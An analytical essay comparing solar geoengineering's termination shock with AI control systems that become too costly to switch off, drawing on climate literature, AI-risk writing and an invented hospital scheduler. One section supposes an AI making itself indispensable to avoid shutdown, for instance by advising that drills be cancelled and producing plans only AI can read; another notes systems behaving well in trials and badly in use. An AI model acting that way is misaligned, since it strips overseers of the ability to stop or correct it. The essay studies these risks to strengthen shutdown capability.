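# Termination shock as a model for AI systems that become too costly to switch off

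## What termination shock is and how it could apply to AI

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if a large programme of solar geoengineering stopped suddenly and did not restart. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), cools the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, but leaves the greenhouse gases in the air. The cooling lasts only as long as someone keeps renewing it. If the world relied on SRM for decades while emissions continued, ending the programme could therefore be dangerous, even if people had come to oppose it.

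A similar problem could arise with AI, because switching off an AI control system could itself do serious damage. An AI control system is one that runs or directs a service society needs, such as power dispatch or hospital triage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring down civilisation, says the common reply that someone can always switch a computer off works in many settings, but assumes that people can spot the danger in time, reach the components responsible, and interrupt them "without creating an even greater hazard". The last assumption is the doubtful one for AI control systems. The comparison with termination shock is an analogy with no established field of research behind it, and findings about particles in the stratosphere are not evidence about software. But the climate research does offer a detailed account of when stopping something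 is harmful.

### A mask over the warming

The most studied form of SRM is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spray reflective particles, or gases that turn into particles, into the stratosphere, above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for a few years in a similar way. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, estimates in *Solar radiation modification* (2025) that keeping the planet about 1°C cooler would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo released in 1991, in the largest climatically significant eruption of the past 140 years.

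The problem is that SRM particles stay in the air for between days and about a year, depending on the method, while the gases most responsible for warming stay for a decade to centuries. The Royal Society therefore describes SRM as "masking" warming, since it holds down the temperature while the gases remain. If net carbon dioxide emissions continue, the gas accumulates and the operators have to inject more and more particles to hold the same temperature. Nobody could know at the start how long this would go on. The Royal Society estimates many decades or even centuries, and even a programme meant only to lower the peak of a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C might run for more than 100 years.

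If the spraying stops, the particles fall out and the carbon dioxide stays. Within one or two decades, the climate returns to roughly the state it would have been in without the spraying. For the same emissions, the planet ends up about as hot as it would have been anyway, so the extra harm comes mostly from the speed of the warming. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), an explainer for general readers, describes a programme that begins in 2035, holds warming at 1.5°C and ends permanently some decades later. Temperatures rebound over about a decade, and could rise at several times the pace of climate change alone. One study it cites found that species would have to migrate almost three times as fast, on average, as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat.

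Nobody has observed termination shock. Field experiments with SRM have been tiny, and the evidence comes mainly from climate models, with volcanic eruptions as a partial check. The analogy is therefore based on a projection, parts of which are uncertain. For example, recent estimates of how much material a given cooling would need differ by more than a factor of two. The rebound is better supported because it follows from the short life of the particles, which scientists have measured after eruptions.

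### Three conditions and a buffer period

Writers on climate policy referred to termination shock for years with little agreement on what would count as one. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) proposed defining it as "a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures" after SRM stops. This would happen only if the SRM was producing a large cooling effect, ended suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer.

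A termination shock occurs only if SRM is cooling the planet substantially, stops abruptly and does not restart soon. A programme that cooled the planet by less than a few tenths of a degree could end overnight without a dramatic rebound. A larger one could wind down over decades or, if it broke down, start again before temperatures had moved much. Parker and Irvine therefore reject the common claim that SRM, once started, can never stop. They also argue that a shock would be unlikely, but that is a separate claim and needs its own defence.

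Termination shock requires SRM to stay off for months because there is a buffer period, the time after a stop in which people can restore the cooling before serious harm begins. Part of this buffer exists because the particles thin out gradually. Measurements after large eruptions give an e-folding time of about one year, so the share still aloft after $t$ years is about $e^{-t}$. About 98% remains after a week and 92% after a month, and the share takes more than eight months to fall below half.

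The rest of the buffer exists because the oceans and atmosphere warm slowly. Parker and Irvine report, from earlier modelling, that if the whole cooling influence vanished instantly, with no lingering particles, about 7% of the eventual warming would arrive within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. This delay adds to the one from the lingering particles. Almost two thirds of the particles would be gone a year after spraying stopped, by the formula above. Yet SRM360 cites a study in which a one-year interruption of a large programme reduced the cooling by only about 20%, and the cooling recovered quickly once the programme resumed.

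Parker and Irvine judge that a restart within a few months would prevent any appreciable rise in temperature, though they do not give an exact length for the buffer period. The length depends on the method and on how much cooling would be lost. Marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean, uses particles that last only days, so its buffer would come almost entirely from the slow warming of land and sea and would shrink to something like weeks.

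### The same conditions for an AI control system

An invented hospital group, with invented numbers, shows how each of Parker and Irvine's conditions might apply to AI. The group hands its scheduling to an AI system, which decides when and in which operating theatre each patient has surgery, which nurses work tonight and which bed will be free by morning.

With SRM, the size of the potential shock depends on how many degrees of cooling the programme supplies. With an AI system, it depends on the fallback gap, which is the service delivered with the system minus what the fallback could deliver on the day the system stopped. The fallback is whatever could take over, whether people, older software or another supplier. A system that does a lot of work can still leave a small gap. If the planners who used to draw up the hospital's schedules still work there and still practise, the hospital could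 lose the system on Monday and run almost normally by Tuesday. A system that does only one obscure job can leave a large gap if nobody else remembers how to do it.

The idea of suddenness applies to AI almost unchanged. If a supplier gives two years' notice, the hospital has time for a phase-out, in which it hires and trains planners before giving up the system, but it has no such time if the supplier cuts the service without warning. Parker and Irvine also distinguish forced stops, which happen against the operators' wishes, from elective stops, where someone with the power to stop the system chooses to. Elective stops look especially awkward for AI because the reason for ordering one may be that the system has turned out to be unsafe, and each extra month of phase-out then means another month of running it.

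The condition about duration needs the most adjustment. "Many months" is specific to the stratosphere, but in general the stop must outlast the buffer period. Many AI control systems would have a far shorter buffer than SRM. SRM360 makes a similar comparison with the power grid: people feel a grid failure almost immediately, whereas an interruption of SRM would have little climatic effect for months. The imagined hospital falls between the two. Tomorrow's operating list already exists and the night staff know their shifts, so the first hours after a stop might pass without trouble, but a few days later nobody would be sure which beds are free. A single stop also has a different buffer period for each kind of harm, since a hip replacement can wait for weeks but an emergency admission cannot wait an hour. A week's pause could be long enough to cause the full shock in a hospital, though it would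 hardly affect the climate.

The climate and AI cases also differ in what people can do during the buffer period. In the climate case, they use it to resume spraying, possibly with backup aircraft. A hospital can similarly reboot a scheduling system that has crashed. But if it switched the system off for making dangerous decisions, it has to bring in the fallback instead, and finding and briefing people generally takes longer than restarting software.

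### How dependence builds up

A fallback gap can be zero when a hospital installs its AI system and large ten years later, without anyone deciding that it should grow. If the planners could arrange 100 operations a week and the new system arranges the same number more cheaply, there is no gap yet.

The gap can open because the fallback decays. Planners retire without being replaced, and younger staff never learn the job. After ten years the remaining staff could arrange perhaps 60 operations a week, leaving a gap of 40, even though the AI system does no more than the planners once did. *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, a Substack essay, describes a hospital in roughly this state, with its equipment intact but too few people used to making complex decisions without AI. Its term for the resulting drop in performance, "AI Withdrawal Shock", means nearly the same thing as termination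 shock. The essay is informal speculation, and evidence is needed to establish whether skills fade this way.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an extreme case of decay. In one scenario, a transformative AI runs a fully automated world and has replaced human-made machines with robotic factories that people cannot operate or maintain without it. When the AI stops working, people have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level of technology and amid violent conflict. The paper leaves open whether this would threaten humanity's existence, since that depends on the state of the world at the time.

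The gap can also open without the fallback getting worse, because demand grows to fill the new capacity. Suppose the planners keep their jobs and skills and could still arrange 100 operations a week. The AI system schedules operations so efficiently that the group takes on more patients, closes one of its sites and performs 150 operations a week at the others, leaving a gap of 50 a week. A drill in which the planners handled their old workload would succeed without revealing the problem.

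The remaining route is that the AI system suppresses a danger that keeps growing. Suppose the hospital group also relies on AI to block intrusions into its computer network, and the attackers improve every year. Staff see a low and steady number of breaches while the attacks become more frequent and skilful, much as carbon dioxide can accumulate while the temperature stays steady. If the defence goes down, the hospital faces today's attacks, which may be far worse than those it faced when it bought the system. A fallback kept unchanged since then would be out of date, even if it still worked perfectly.

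Only the growing danger is masking in the strict sense, which limits how much of the climate research applies to AI. When SRM ends, the world returns to roughly where it would have been without it. A hospital that has lost its planners is worse off than if it had never bought the system, until it trains new ones, so the comparison with SRM understates the harm in that respect. The comparison also overstates how long the harm could last, because a hospital can train planners in a few years, while carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries.

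None of this has to be visible while the system is running. The hospital's waiting times could look excellent until the scheduling stops. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a chapter on stratospheric aerosol injection and catastrophic risk, uses the term "latent risk" for a risk that is dormant under one set of conditions and active under another.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional treatise argues that people would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine at once, along with all knowledge of how to make more. It therefore opposes destroying all machines, but recommends destroying every one that people can spare before their dependence gets worse. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, where a single Machine meets all their needs, and they abolish the respirators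 that once let them walk on the surface. They serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence" until nobody understands the whole of it, and then they learn that the apparatus for repairs itself needs repairing. When everything fails, some of the crowd scream for respirators. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay by Sun Microsystems cofounder Bill Joy, quotes a prediction by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that people would drift into such dependence on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning, which is that the decisions needed to keep the system running would become too complex for people to make.

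Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, compared geoengineering and AI in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014). The paper treats both as technologies that might greatly improve human life but might also fail so badly that civilisation would not survive. For geoengineering, the feared failure is an abrupt halt, above all a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic stops the injections and rapid warming then hits people already struggling with the first disaster. Baum estimated that the particles last five or ten years, much longer than Parker and Irvine's one year, and measurements after eruptions support the shorter figure. For artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, the feared failure is that the AI takes control and kills everyone while pursuing whatever goal its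 programmers gave it. Baum wrote that the two dilemmas can look a lot alike, because desperate circumstances would make either gamble more tempting. This compares decisions to launch the technologies, and Baum did not extend the idea of an abrupt halt to AI. The paper comes closest to doing so in discussing the film *Transcendence* (2014), in which people persuade a powerful and in many ways beneficial AI to shut itself down, and lose the internet along with it. Baum thought one could make a case for leaving that AI on, since losing the internet and other electronics might severely limit what civilisation could ever become.

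## The view that dependence will make the off switch unusable

Baum argued that the AI in *Transcendence* should be left running because people would lose too much if it were shut down. Some writers on AI risk expect people to accept the same reasoning in real life. The off switch would still work, but people would depend on the system so heavily that nobody with the authority to switch it off would be willing to.

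People who hold this view expect dependence on AI systems to grow until stopping them would be too disruptive, even though many people can see it growing. They also expect that people will then keep a system running even after finding a good reason to stop it.

### How competition removes the alternatives

In a short passage, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, describes step by step how dependence grows and calls the process "erosion of control". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI.

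The process begins when companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that allow it. These companies then give in or lose business. Keeping human managers in charge of the AI does not solve the problem, because commerce now moves too fast for them to follow. Replacing the managers comes to seem inevitable, though nobody set out to give up authority.

Other organisations then need more AI to keep up with the operations that AI manages. Systems that started by writing emails end up running whole departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. Eventually people cannot remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and they have lost the skills they would need to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Armed forces also become dependent, because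 a military that gave up its AI would be no match for one that kept it.

The step about pace matters for termination shock because it can create a fallback gap without any of the earlier causes. Suppose the planners at the imagined hospital group keep their jobs and skills, and the hospital still performs 100 operations a week. But the ambulance service, the blood bank and the neighbouring hospitals now run on AI too, and they revise their bookings every few minutes. If the AI at the hospital were switched off, planners working by telephone could not keep up, and could perhaps arrange 70 operations. The gap of 30 comes entirely from what other organisations did, and the hospital cannot close it alone.

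Hendrycks and colleagues forecast this but give little evidence for the individual steps. Competition probably works as they describe in industries with many firms and thin margins. But a grid operator or a public hospital often has no direct competitor and could do without AI for years. Tight budgets and comparisons with cheaper services would still push it to adopt AI, but more slowly.

The rest of the paper assumes that people can stop AI. It mainly proposes that states deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. This is consistent with the view that dependence will make the off switch unusable if the sabotage hits systems still in development, on which nobody yet depends. Once the same data centres also run hospitals and power dispatch, attacking them would shut down those services too.

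### Institutions that stop needing people

As people come to depend on AI, institutions may stop needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Voting and consumer choice are the visible controls on these institutions, but the need for human work may be a stronger one. For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and how people spend that income guides what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI does all this work, institutions could drift away from what people want even while each AI system does exactly what its operators asked.

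The paper's present-day example is the rentier state, a government funded mainly by something like oil revenue. Such governments need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

Kulveit and colleagues write about the loss of human influence in general, but their argument also applies to shutdowns. The people who suffer most from a system that keeps running might have the least say over whether it stops. Workers whom nobody needs cannot force a shutdown by striking, and a government funded by AI profits would lose its own income if it ordered one. So even if a shutdown would benefit most of the population, there might be nobody both able and willing to order it.

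The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for a task once they expect AI to take it over. A student who thinks software will soon schedule operations does not become a hospital planner, so the hospital's human fallback starts to shrink before it has bought any software. This can happen whether or not existing planners lose their skills.

People also cannot easily use one institution to repair another. If AI takes most jobs, the state can tax the companies and share out the money. But citizens then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes, so they lose bargaining power in politics as well as in the economy.

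The argument is strongest if AI replaces nearly all human work, because workers who are still needed for even a few essential tasks keep some power to refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore relies on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for ten years, hospitals and governments would have time to notice what they had lost and train people again.

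### Who would do the unplugging

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer became a post called *Can't we just unplug it?*, which describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug. The system may gain power too quickly, go unnoticed, have no single point of failure, defend itself or spread. Other things people value may also depend on it.

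A system that people depend on is hard to unplug partly because the resulting losses make unplugging it a worse choice. Sourbut thinks it may matter more that the people who would bear those losses have a reason to resist. This raises the question of who "we" are when people say "we" can unplug it.

In the hospital example, the board might want to stop the scheduling system after finding a dangerous fault. Surgeons would object because they would lose their operating lists, and patients who have waited a year for a new hip would object too. The supplier would promise a repair by Friday. All of them would face a certain and immediate loss, while stopping the system only might prevent an accident. Legal power to order a shutdown would help, but whoever held it would still have to deal with these objections.

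Sourbut points to energy production, where people have struggled to act together even though the climate risk is relatively clear. Sourbut expects agreement to be harder on AI, where the danger is more ambiguous. Energy is a fair precedent for delay but a weaker one for an unusable off switch, because some countries have closed their coal power stations despite resistance from people who depended on them.

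Sourbut expected that the earliest pressure against unplugging AI might come as much from emotional dependence and concern for the welfare of AI systems as from economic need. That seems more likely for a chatbot that people regard as a friend than for software that dispatches electricity.

### An AI that makes itself indispensable

A capable AI might have a reason to encourage this dependence, although in the argument so far it does nothing to bring it about. An AI can usually do more towards a goal while it is running, so staying in operation could be useful to it even if nobody gave it that aim. Openly resisting a shutdown would alarm its operators, so it might instead make itself indispensable, which would look like good service. A scheduling system with this strategy could advise the hospital to cancel its drills to save money, produce plans that only another AI can read, and accept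 every new task the staff offered.

The case for this view rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* grants that an AI could come to value continued operation as a means to other goals, but says this depends on the system and its constraints, and that capable AI need not resist intervention. Sourbut notes that any system, or its designer, has an incentive to make the system hard to unplug, but attributes the incentive to create dependence mainly to developers competing for market share. An AI would have clearer reasons of its own to develop concealment, defence and expansion.

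This reasoning can explain why an AI might pursue the strategy, but it cannot show that one has. Observing the AI's behaviour might not settle the question either, because a system that simply does its job well creates much the same dependence. The most useful evidence would be choices that weaken the fallback without improving the service, such as making plans unreadable for no good reason. The wider view does not depend on this argument, because a company that wants to keep its customers has similar reasons to make its product hard to leave.

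### The pessimists on geoengineering

Some of the writers most worried about solar geoengineering also expect that people would find it very hard to stop. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) argue that fear of the rebound would keep the spraying going even if some people had reservations, so the programme would be stable until an outside shock stopped it. If a broad coalition ran the programme and many members could continue alone, the shock would have to be enormous. Neither the Second World War nor the First World War together with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because both left major industrial countries able to carry on. A worse pandemic or a nuclear war might be enough.

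A programme this robust would fail only after another catastrophe had devastated the world. Survivors without trade, fuel or fertiliser would face warming of around 2°C per decade. Farmers might not know which crops would grow from one year to the next, or might not have the seed. Baum and colleagues call their account exploratory, but they could not rule out human extinction.

They also derive a rule for deciding whether to use SRM at all. If the aim is to avoid the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, SRM is worth using when this quantity is above zero:

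$$P(R)\,P(L\mid R)\;-\;P(D^*)\,P(L\mid D)$$

Here $L$ is the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, $R$ is climate change with neither SRM nor another catastrophe, and $D$ is the double catastrophe. $D^*$ covers disasters that civilisation would survive without SRM but not with it. The first term is the risk SRM removes, and the second is the risk it adds. The rule assumes that successful SRM carries almost no risk of permanent loss. It also leaves out sudden stops without an outside disaster, because the incentive to continue should make them rare.

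The second term depends on wars and pandemics, which may have nothing to do with the climate. An AI control system would be similarly exposed. Even if nobody dares to switch off the hospital's scheduling system, a war can still cut the power or destroy the data centre. Dependence makes a deliberate shutdown less likely, but it also makes a forced one more damaging. A forced shutdown might also come when the hospital is already full of casualties.

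*A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, by Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, finds that latent risk may be the largest danger of stratospheric aerosol injection. The technology would make the likely climate outcomes milder and the unlikely ones much worse, because a disaster large enough to stop the injections would also cause termination shock. They cite a model that estimates the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance over fifty years would be about 36%. For a large solar storm, they report estimates from 0.46% to 20.3% over roughly a decade, a range too wide to be of much use.

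Tang and Kemp limit their warning to the greatest disasters and to programmes that mask a large amount of warming. They think limited SRM under well-coordinated governance would most likely do good.

The other fear about geoengineering is that people would keep it going after discovering that it did harm. Suppose that after thirty years of spraying, scientists found that it was weakening the monsoon. Tang and Kemp think a phase-out could be far too slow because of lock-in, where past investments in a technology keep it in use. They add that the fossil fuel industry and others who benefited from SRM would have reasons to use it to delay emissions cuts, and perhaps to expand it.

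In MIT Technology Review's *Here's the reason we'd never halt a geoengineering project midway through* (2018), the climate scientist Ken Caldeira said that if stopping something would be catastrophic, people usually treat that as a reason to continue. In the debate over SRM this is reassuring, because it suggests that governments would not cause a termination shock through carelessness. It is much less reassuring when the system itself is dangerous, because the fear that keeps people from recklessly shutting down a useful AI control system would also keep them from shutting down a faulty one when they should.

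### Whether tested fallbacks answer the argument

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, accepts much of this reasoning. An organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, and still find the system harder and harder to stop because the organisation has no workable alternative. According to the paper, this is not inevitable, because independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise and tested transition procedures can all make stopping easier. The paper's proposed test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, since they may have a formal right to withdraw that they cannot use.

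The fallback also must not share the fault that prompted the shutdown. A second copy of the hospital's scheduling system in another city would help after a fire, but not if the hospital had stopped the first copy for making dangerous decisions, because the second would make them too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that extra copies can make a hazardous process harder to interrupt.

This objection defeats the claim that the off switch must become unusable. The hospital could pay enough planners to run the schedule by hand one week every quarter, which would keep the fallback gap small. The pessimists' best reply is that the hospital probably would not do this. The planners cost money every year and may seem to earn nothing until a shutdown, so the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would push the hospital to let them go.

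The political theorist McKinnon makes a similar reply about geoengineering in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*. Parker and Irvine had argued that the world's largest economies could afford to restart SRM even after an extreme disaster. McKinnon answers that states have long been able to afford measures against climate change but failed to take them. Tang and Kemp give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Three billion more vaccine doses would have cost at most about $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet production stayed low.

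There is also evidence against this view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, though it does not assume that the same will happen with AI in time. Regulators matter here because they can impose the same burden on everyone. If a health ministry made every hospital run by hand for one week each quarter, a hospital that kept its planners would no longer be at a disadvantage, and the competitive pressure would be much weaker. The ministry would have to keep raising the standard, because a drill that worked last year might fail once the ambulance service and the blood bank had sped up again.

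Armed forces are a harder case because no regulator can make rival states keep their soldiers practised at fighting without AI. A state that did so alone would have to pay for the training, while its rivals spent their money on better weapons.

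## The view that a damaging stop can be made unlikely

Pessimists worry that fear of termination shock would keep a harmful programme going. Parker and Irvine see a benefit in that fear, because governments that expect a sudden end to SRM to be disastrous have a strong reason to guard against one, and the precautions would be fairly simple. The dispute continues. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports that in June 2026 four climate scientists warned in The Guardian that SRM, once begun, could not be allowed to lapse for a century or more.

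Parker and Irvine agree that a sudden lapse in a large programme would be dangerous, but they object that researchers had studied the damage and neglected its likelihood. Most modelling studies simulated an instant, permanent shutdown of an enormous programme and measured the warming. Parker and Irvine instead asked how a programme could end and what would have to go wrong at each step.

### Attack, catastrophe and political choice

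An attack on the equipment could cause a damaging stop. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so attackers would have to get past the defences at several of them and disable much of the fleet. The owners would then have months to repair the damage, and any other capable country with spare aircraft could take over the spraying. Termination shock would follow only if the defences, repairs and backups all failed. However, Parker and Irvine note that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once.

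A wider catastrophe could leave the aircraft intact but take away the money or political order that keeps them flying. This would cause a shock only if the countries running SRM could no longer continue and no other country could take over before temperatures rose. Parker and Irvine assume a first-year cost of $50 billion, which was above the highest projection at the time, and world output of nearly $62 trillion. Output would have to fall by over 90%, to about $5 trillion, before SRM cost the 20 largest economies more than 1% of their combined remaining output. The United States or China could pay for SRM alone with less than 1% of its output, even after that output had fallen by 70%. By comparison, the First World War and Spanish influenza together cut Europe's output by 13%, the Great Depression by 8% and the Second World War by 21%.

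These figures show that a badly damaged world could afford SRM, but it might no longer have the pilots, fuel and working airfields to carry it out.

Politicians could also end SRM on purpose. Opponents would first have to win power in a country that does the spraying. They would then have to prefer termination shock to every milder option, such as different particles, different spraying sites or a phase-out, and stop every other country from continuing the spraying. A phase-out that kept the added warming to 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling. Parker and Irvine point out that people who object to a nuclear power station near their homes do not want it closed by a meltdown, and they doubt that many opponents of SRM would go so far either.

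Harm from SRM itself could lead to a damaging stop only if it looked worse than termination shock and had gone undetected through years of testing and gradual build-up. Parker and Irvine think a harm that large would probably show up early.

Their argument depends most on the last step, because no single country can end SRM if several can spray. A country determined to stop SRM might still try to cancel the cooling, for instance by releasing a warming agent. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) examines this option, called counter-geoengineering.

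### Spread out, cheap and slow to cause harm

Parker and Irvine conclude that SRM could withstand almost anything short of a global calamity under certain conditions. It would need to operate from many sites, so that no local disaster could stop it, and be cheap enough for several countries to run their own systems or keep backups. An interruption would also need to take a long time to cause harm. Backups depend on this delay, since one that takes two months to launch is useful only if the harm takes longer than that to arrive.

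They compare SRM with food production and electricity, which few people expect to stop for good. Electricity illustrates the first two features but not the slowness.

McKinnon doubts that the first two features would work as claimed. Having many sites helps only if each can do the whole job. If China made the drones, Russia the nozzles, Iran the sulphur compounds and Canada the monitoring systems, an earthquake in China could stop the whole programme. A complete second set of equipment would avoid this, but would at least double the cost. The added cost is a limited objection, because on Parker and Irvine's numbers, world output would still have to fall by more than 80% before a programme at twice the price cost over 1% of what remained.

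McKinnon's more serious objection is that any country with its own complete backup would have a motive to sabotage the shared system, since it could then step in and control the world's temperature. The backup could therefore cause the termination it was meant to prevent. How likely this is depends on how much rival states would trust one another over many decades, and McKinnon argues that nobody is entitled to assume the best when the possible losses are so large.

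Parker and Irvine admit that people do not always take obvious precautions, citing the levees that failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear plant, which was exposed to a tsunami. They claim that a resilient system would be feasible, but acknowledge that people might not build one.

### The dispute over best cases

Sanderson, Baur and colleagues criticise the research behind such judgements in the preprint *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* (2026). They argue that climate models of SRM typically assume an idealised best case of perfect global cooperation and uninterrupted spraying. Ignoring political shocks does little harm in studies of greenhouse gases, because their effects build up over decades, and even COVID-19 barely changed the global climate. But SRM acts within years, so a failed agreement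 could change temperatures before governments had settled their dispute.

The preprint describes five kinds of programme. In the idealised one, the world cooperates, the spraying is reliable and emissions fall. In three others, cooperation is patchy, rival blocs use SRM against each other, or a coalition cools the planet to suit itself. In the fifth, the spraying works so well that governments lose interest in cutting emissions. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that weather varies from year to year, so a country might blame SRM for an ordinary drought and demand that the spraying stop. Careful testing beforehand would not prevent that, so an elective stop is somewhat easier to imagine than Parker and Irvine suggest.

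The public reviews were harsh. Daniele Visioni, who has helped design the model experiments in question, called the preprint's target a "strawman" and pointed to existing simulations of abrupt endings, phase-outs and unilateral programmes. Ben Kravitz, who also helped design the experiments, recommended rejection, partly because listing things that might go wrong without giving their probabilities is not a risk assessment. In replies dated 4 March 2026, Sanderson and colleagues withdrew the word "naïve" and the phrase "systematically distorted evidence base". They now call their argument "strictly additive", meaning that the idealised simulations are sound but researchers also need models in which politics and climate affect each other.

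Kravitz's point about probabilities also counts against Parker and Irvine, who name the conditions for a shock without estimating how likely each one is. A long list of conditions suggests that an event is improbable only if the conditions are largely independent. A nuclear war could, in a single day, destroy the aircraft, wreck the economies that pay for them and end cooperation. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* adds that an extreme solar storm could damage satellites, electronics and aviation across the world, including backups. Parker and Irvine accept that few policies could help in a catastrophe of that size.

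### An AI service built on the same plan

Parker and Irvine do not discuss AI; the analogy extends their plan to it. To spread out its scheduling system, the imagined hospital group would buy scheduling from two suppliers whose data centres are on different power grids. McKinnon's objection also applies here, because if both suppliers rent the same data centre, or build on the same underlying model, the group still has a single point of failure.

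The claim that backups are cheap holds only partly for AI systems. The hospital could store a copy of its scheduling software for almost nothing, but running the copy takes computer chips, electricity, technicians and an up-to-date record of every bed and patient, all of which cost money year-round.

The hospital cannot have the third feature, because its buffer period is too short. This is a serious loss, since SRM360 treats the long delay before harm as one of the main reasons the risk from SRM may be manageable. The hospital can compensate by responding faster. Automatic switching could start the second supplier's system within seconds of the first failing, and planners with paper lists could take over if every computer were down.

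With these measures in place, a fire, a bankruptcy or a severed cable would probably do little harm. Parker and Irvine's approach therefore works fairly well against forced stops of AI systems, though it costs more and leaves less room for error than it does for solar geoengineering.

### When someone wants the system to stop

Geoengineering researchers fear a stop that almost nobody wants, but in AI safety the stop may be the remedy, and automatic switching could undo it. If the hospital's board shut down its scheduler because it was making dangerous decisions, the switching could start the stored copy within seconds, with every safeguard working as its designers intended.

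The lack of a single point of failure can therefore be a benefit or a danger. Parker and Irvine argue that it makes SRM resilient, but Sourbut lists it among six properties that make an AI system hard to unplug.

Parker and Irvine call it a "double-edged sword" that no country could end SRM alone. A minority of people, or conceivably a majority, might suffer serious harm from the programme and be unable to stop it, especially if they were poor and had little political voice. Parker and Irvine also concede that their analysis strengthens the worry about lock-in, because stopping could be very difficult unless the most powerful states agreed. Similarly, an AI system that dispatches ambulances for five health authorities, any of which can restart it, would keep running even if the one authority whose villages wait longest objected.

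Their confidence that testing would reveal serious harm is also less justified for AI. An AI system might behave well in a trial and badly in use, whereas measuring a sulphate particle doesn't change how it behaves.

One reply is to separate the service from the system that provides it. Patients need a surgery schedule, but it does not matter to them which software produces it. The hospital could make sure that something always produces tomorrow's list while keeping every individual scheduler removable. A shutdown order would then apply to all copies of a system. The automatic switching could start a copy after a breakdown, but after an order it would have to start a different system or call in the planners.

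Parker and Irvine similarly recommend developing alternative methods of cooling the climate, so that operators could drop one with bad side effects and keep the cooling. This redundancy answers much of the objection about stops that people want, provided that the substitute is safe.

### A fault in every substitute

The reply fails when several AI systems share a flaw, because the reason for stopping one is then a reason for stopping them all. The climate case has the same limit. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* notes that a poor choice of particle could badly deplete the ozone layer. A better particle might solve that problem, but if the harm came from dimming the sunlight, any particle that dimmed it enough would cause the same harm.

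Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the hospital has stopped its scheduler and can turn to $n$ substitutes. Each has a chance $q$ of being unusable for a reason of its own, and there is a chance $c$ that the original fault affects them all. The chance that the hospital has no usable substitute is

$$c+(1-c)\,q^{n}$$

With three substitutes and $q$ at 10%, separate faults alone would give the hospital a 0.1% chance of having no working substitute. Adding a 2% chance of a common fault ($c$) raises that 21-fold, to about 2.1%. Ten more substitutes would barely help, because the total cannot fall below $c$.

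These numbers are invented, and nobody knows $c$ for real AI control systems, but experiments suggest that it would be a mistake to assume it is zero. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents built on models from several companies write the same missile-defence program, a task taken from a famous 1986 experiment with human programmers. Forty-eight versions passed an entry test and then ran on the same million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would have been expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

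Redundancy still helped, since single versions failed 387 times on average and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. But the groups would have failed less than once on average if the errors had been independent, so the shared errors removed much of the protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

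Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies built them. A hospital that buys the two best schedulers on the market might therefore get less protection than it expects.

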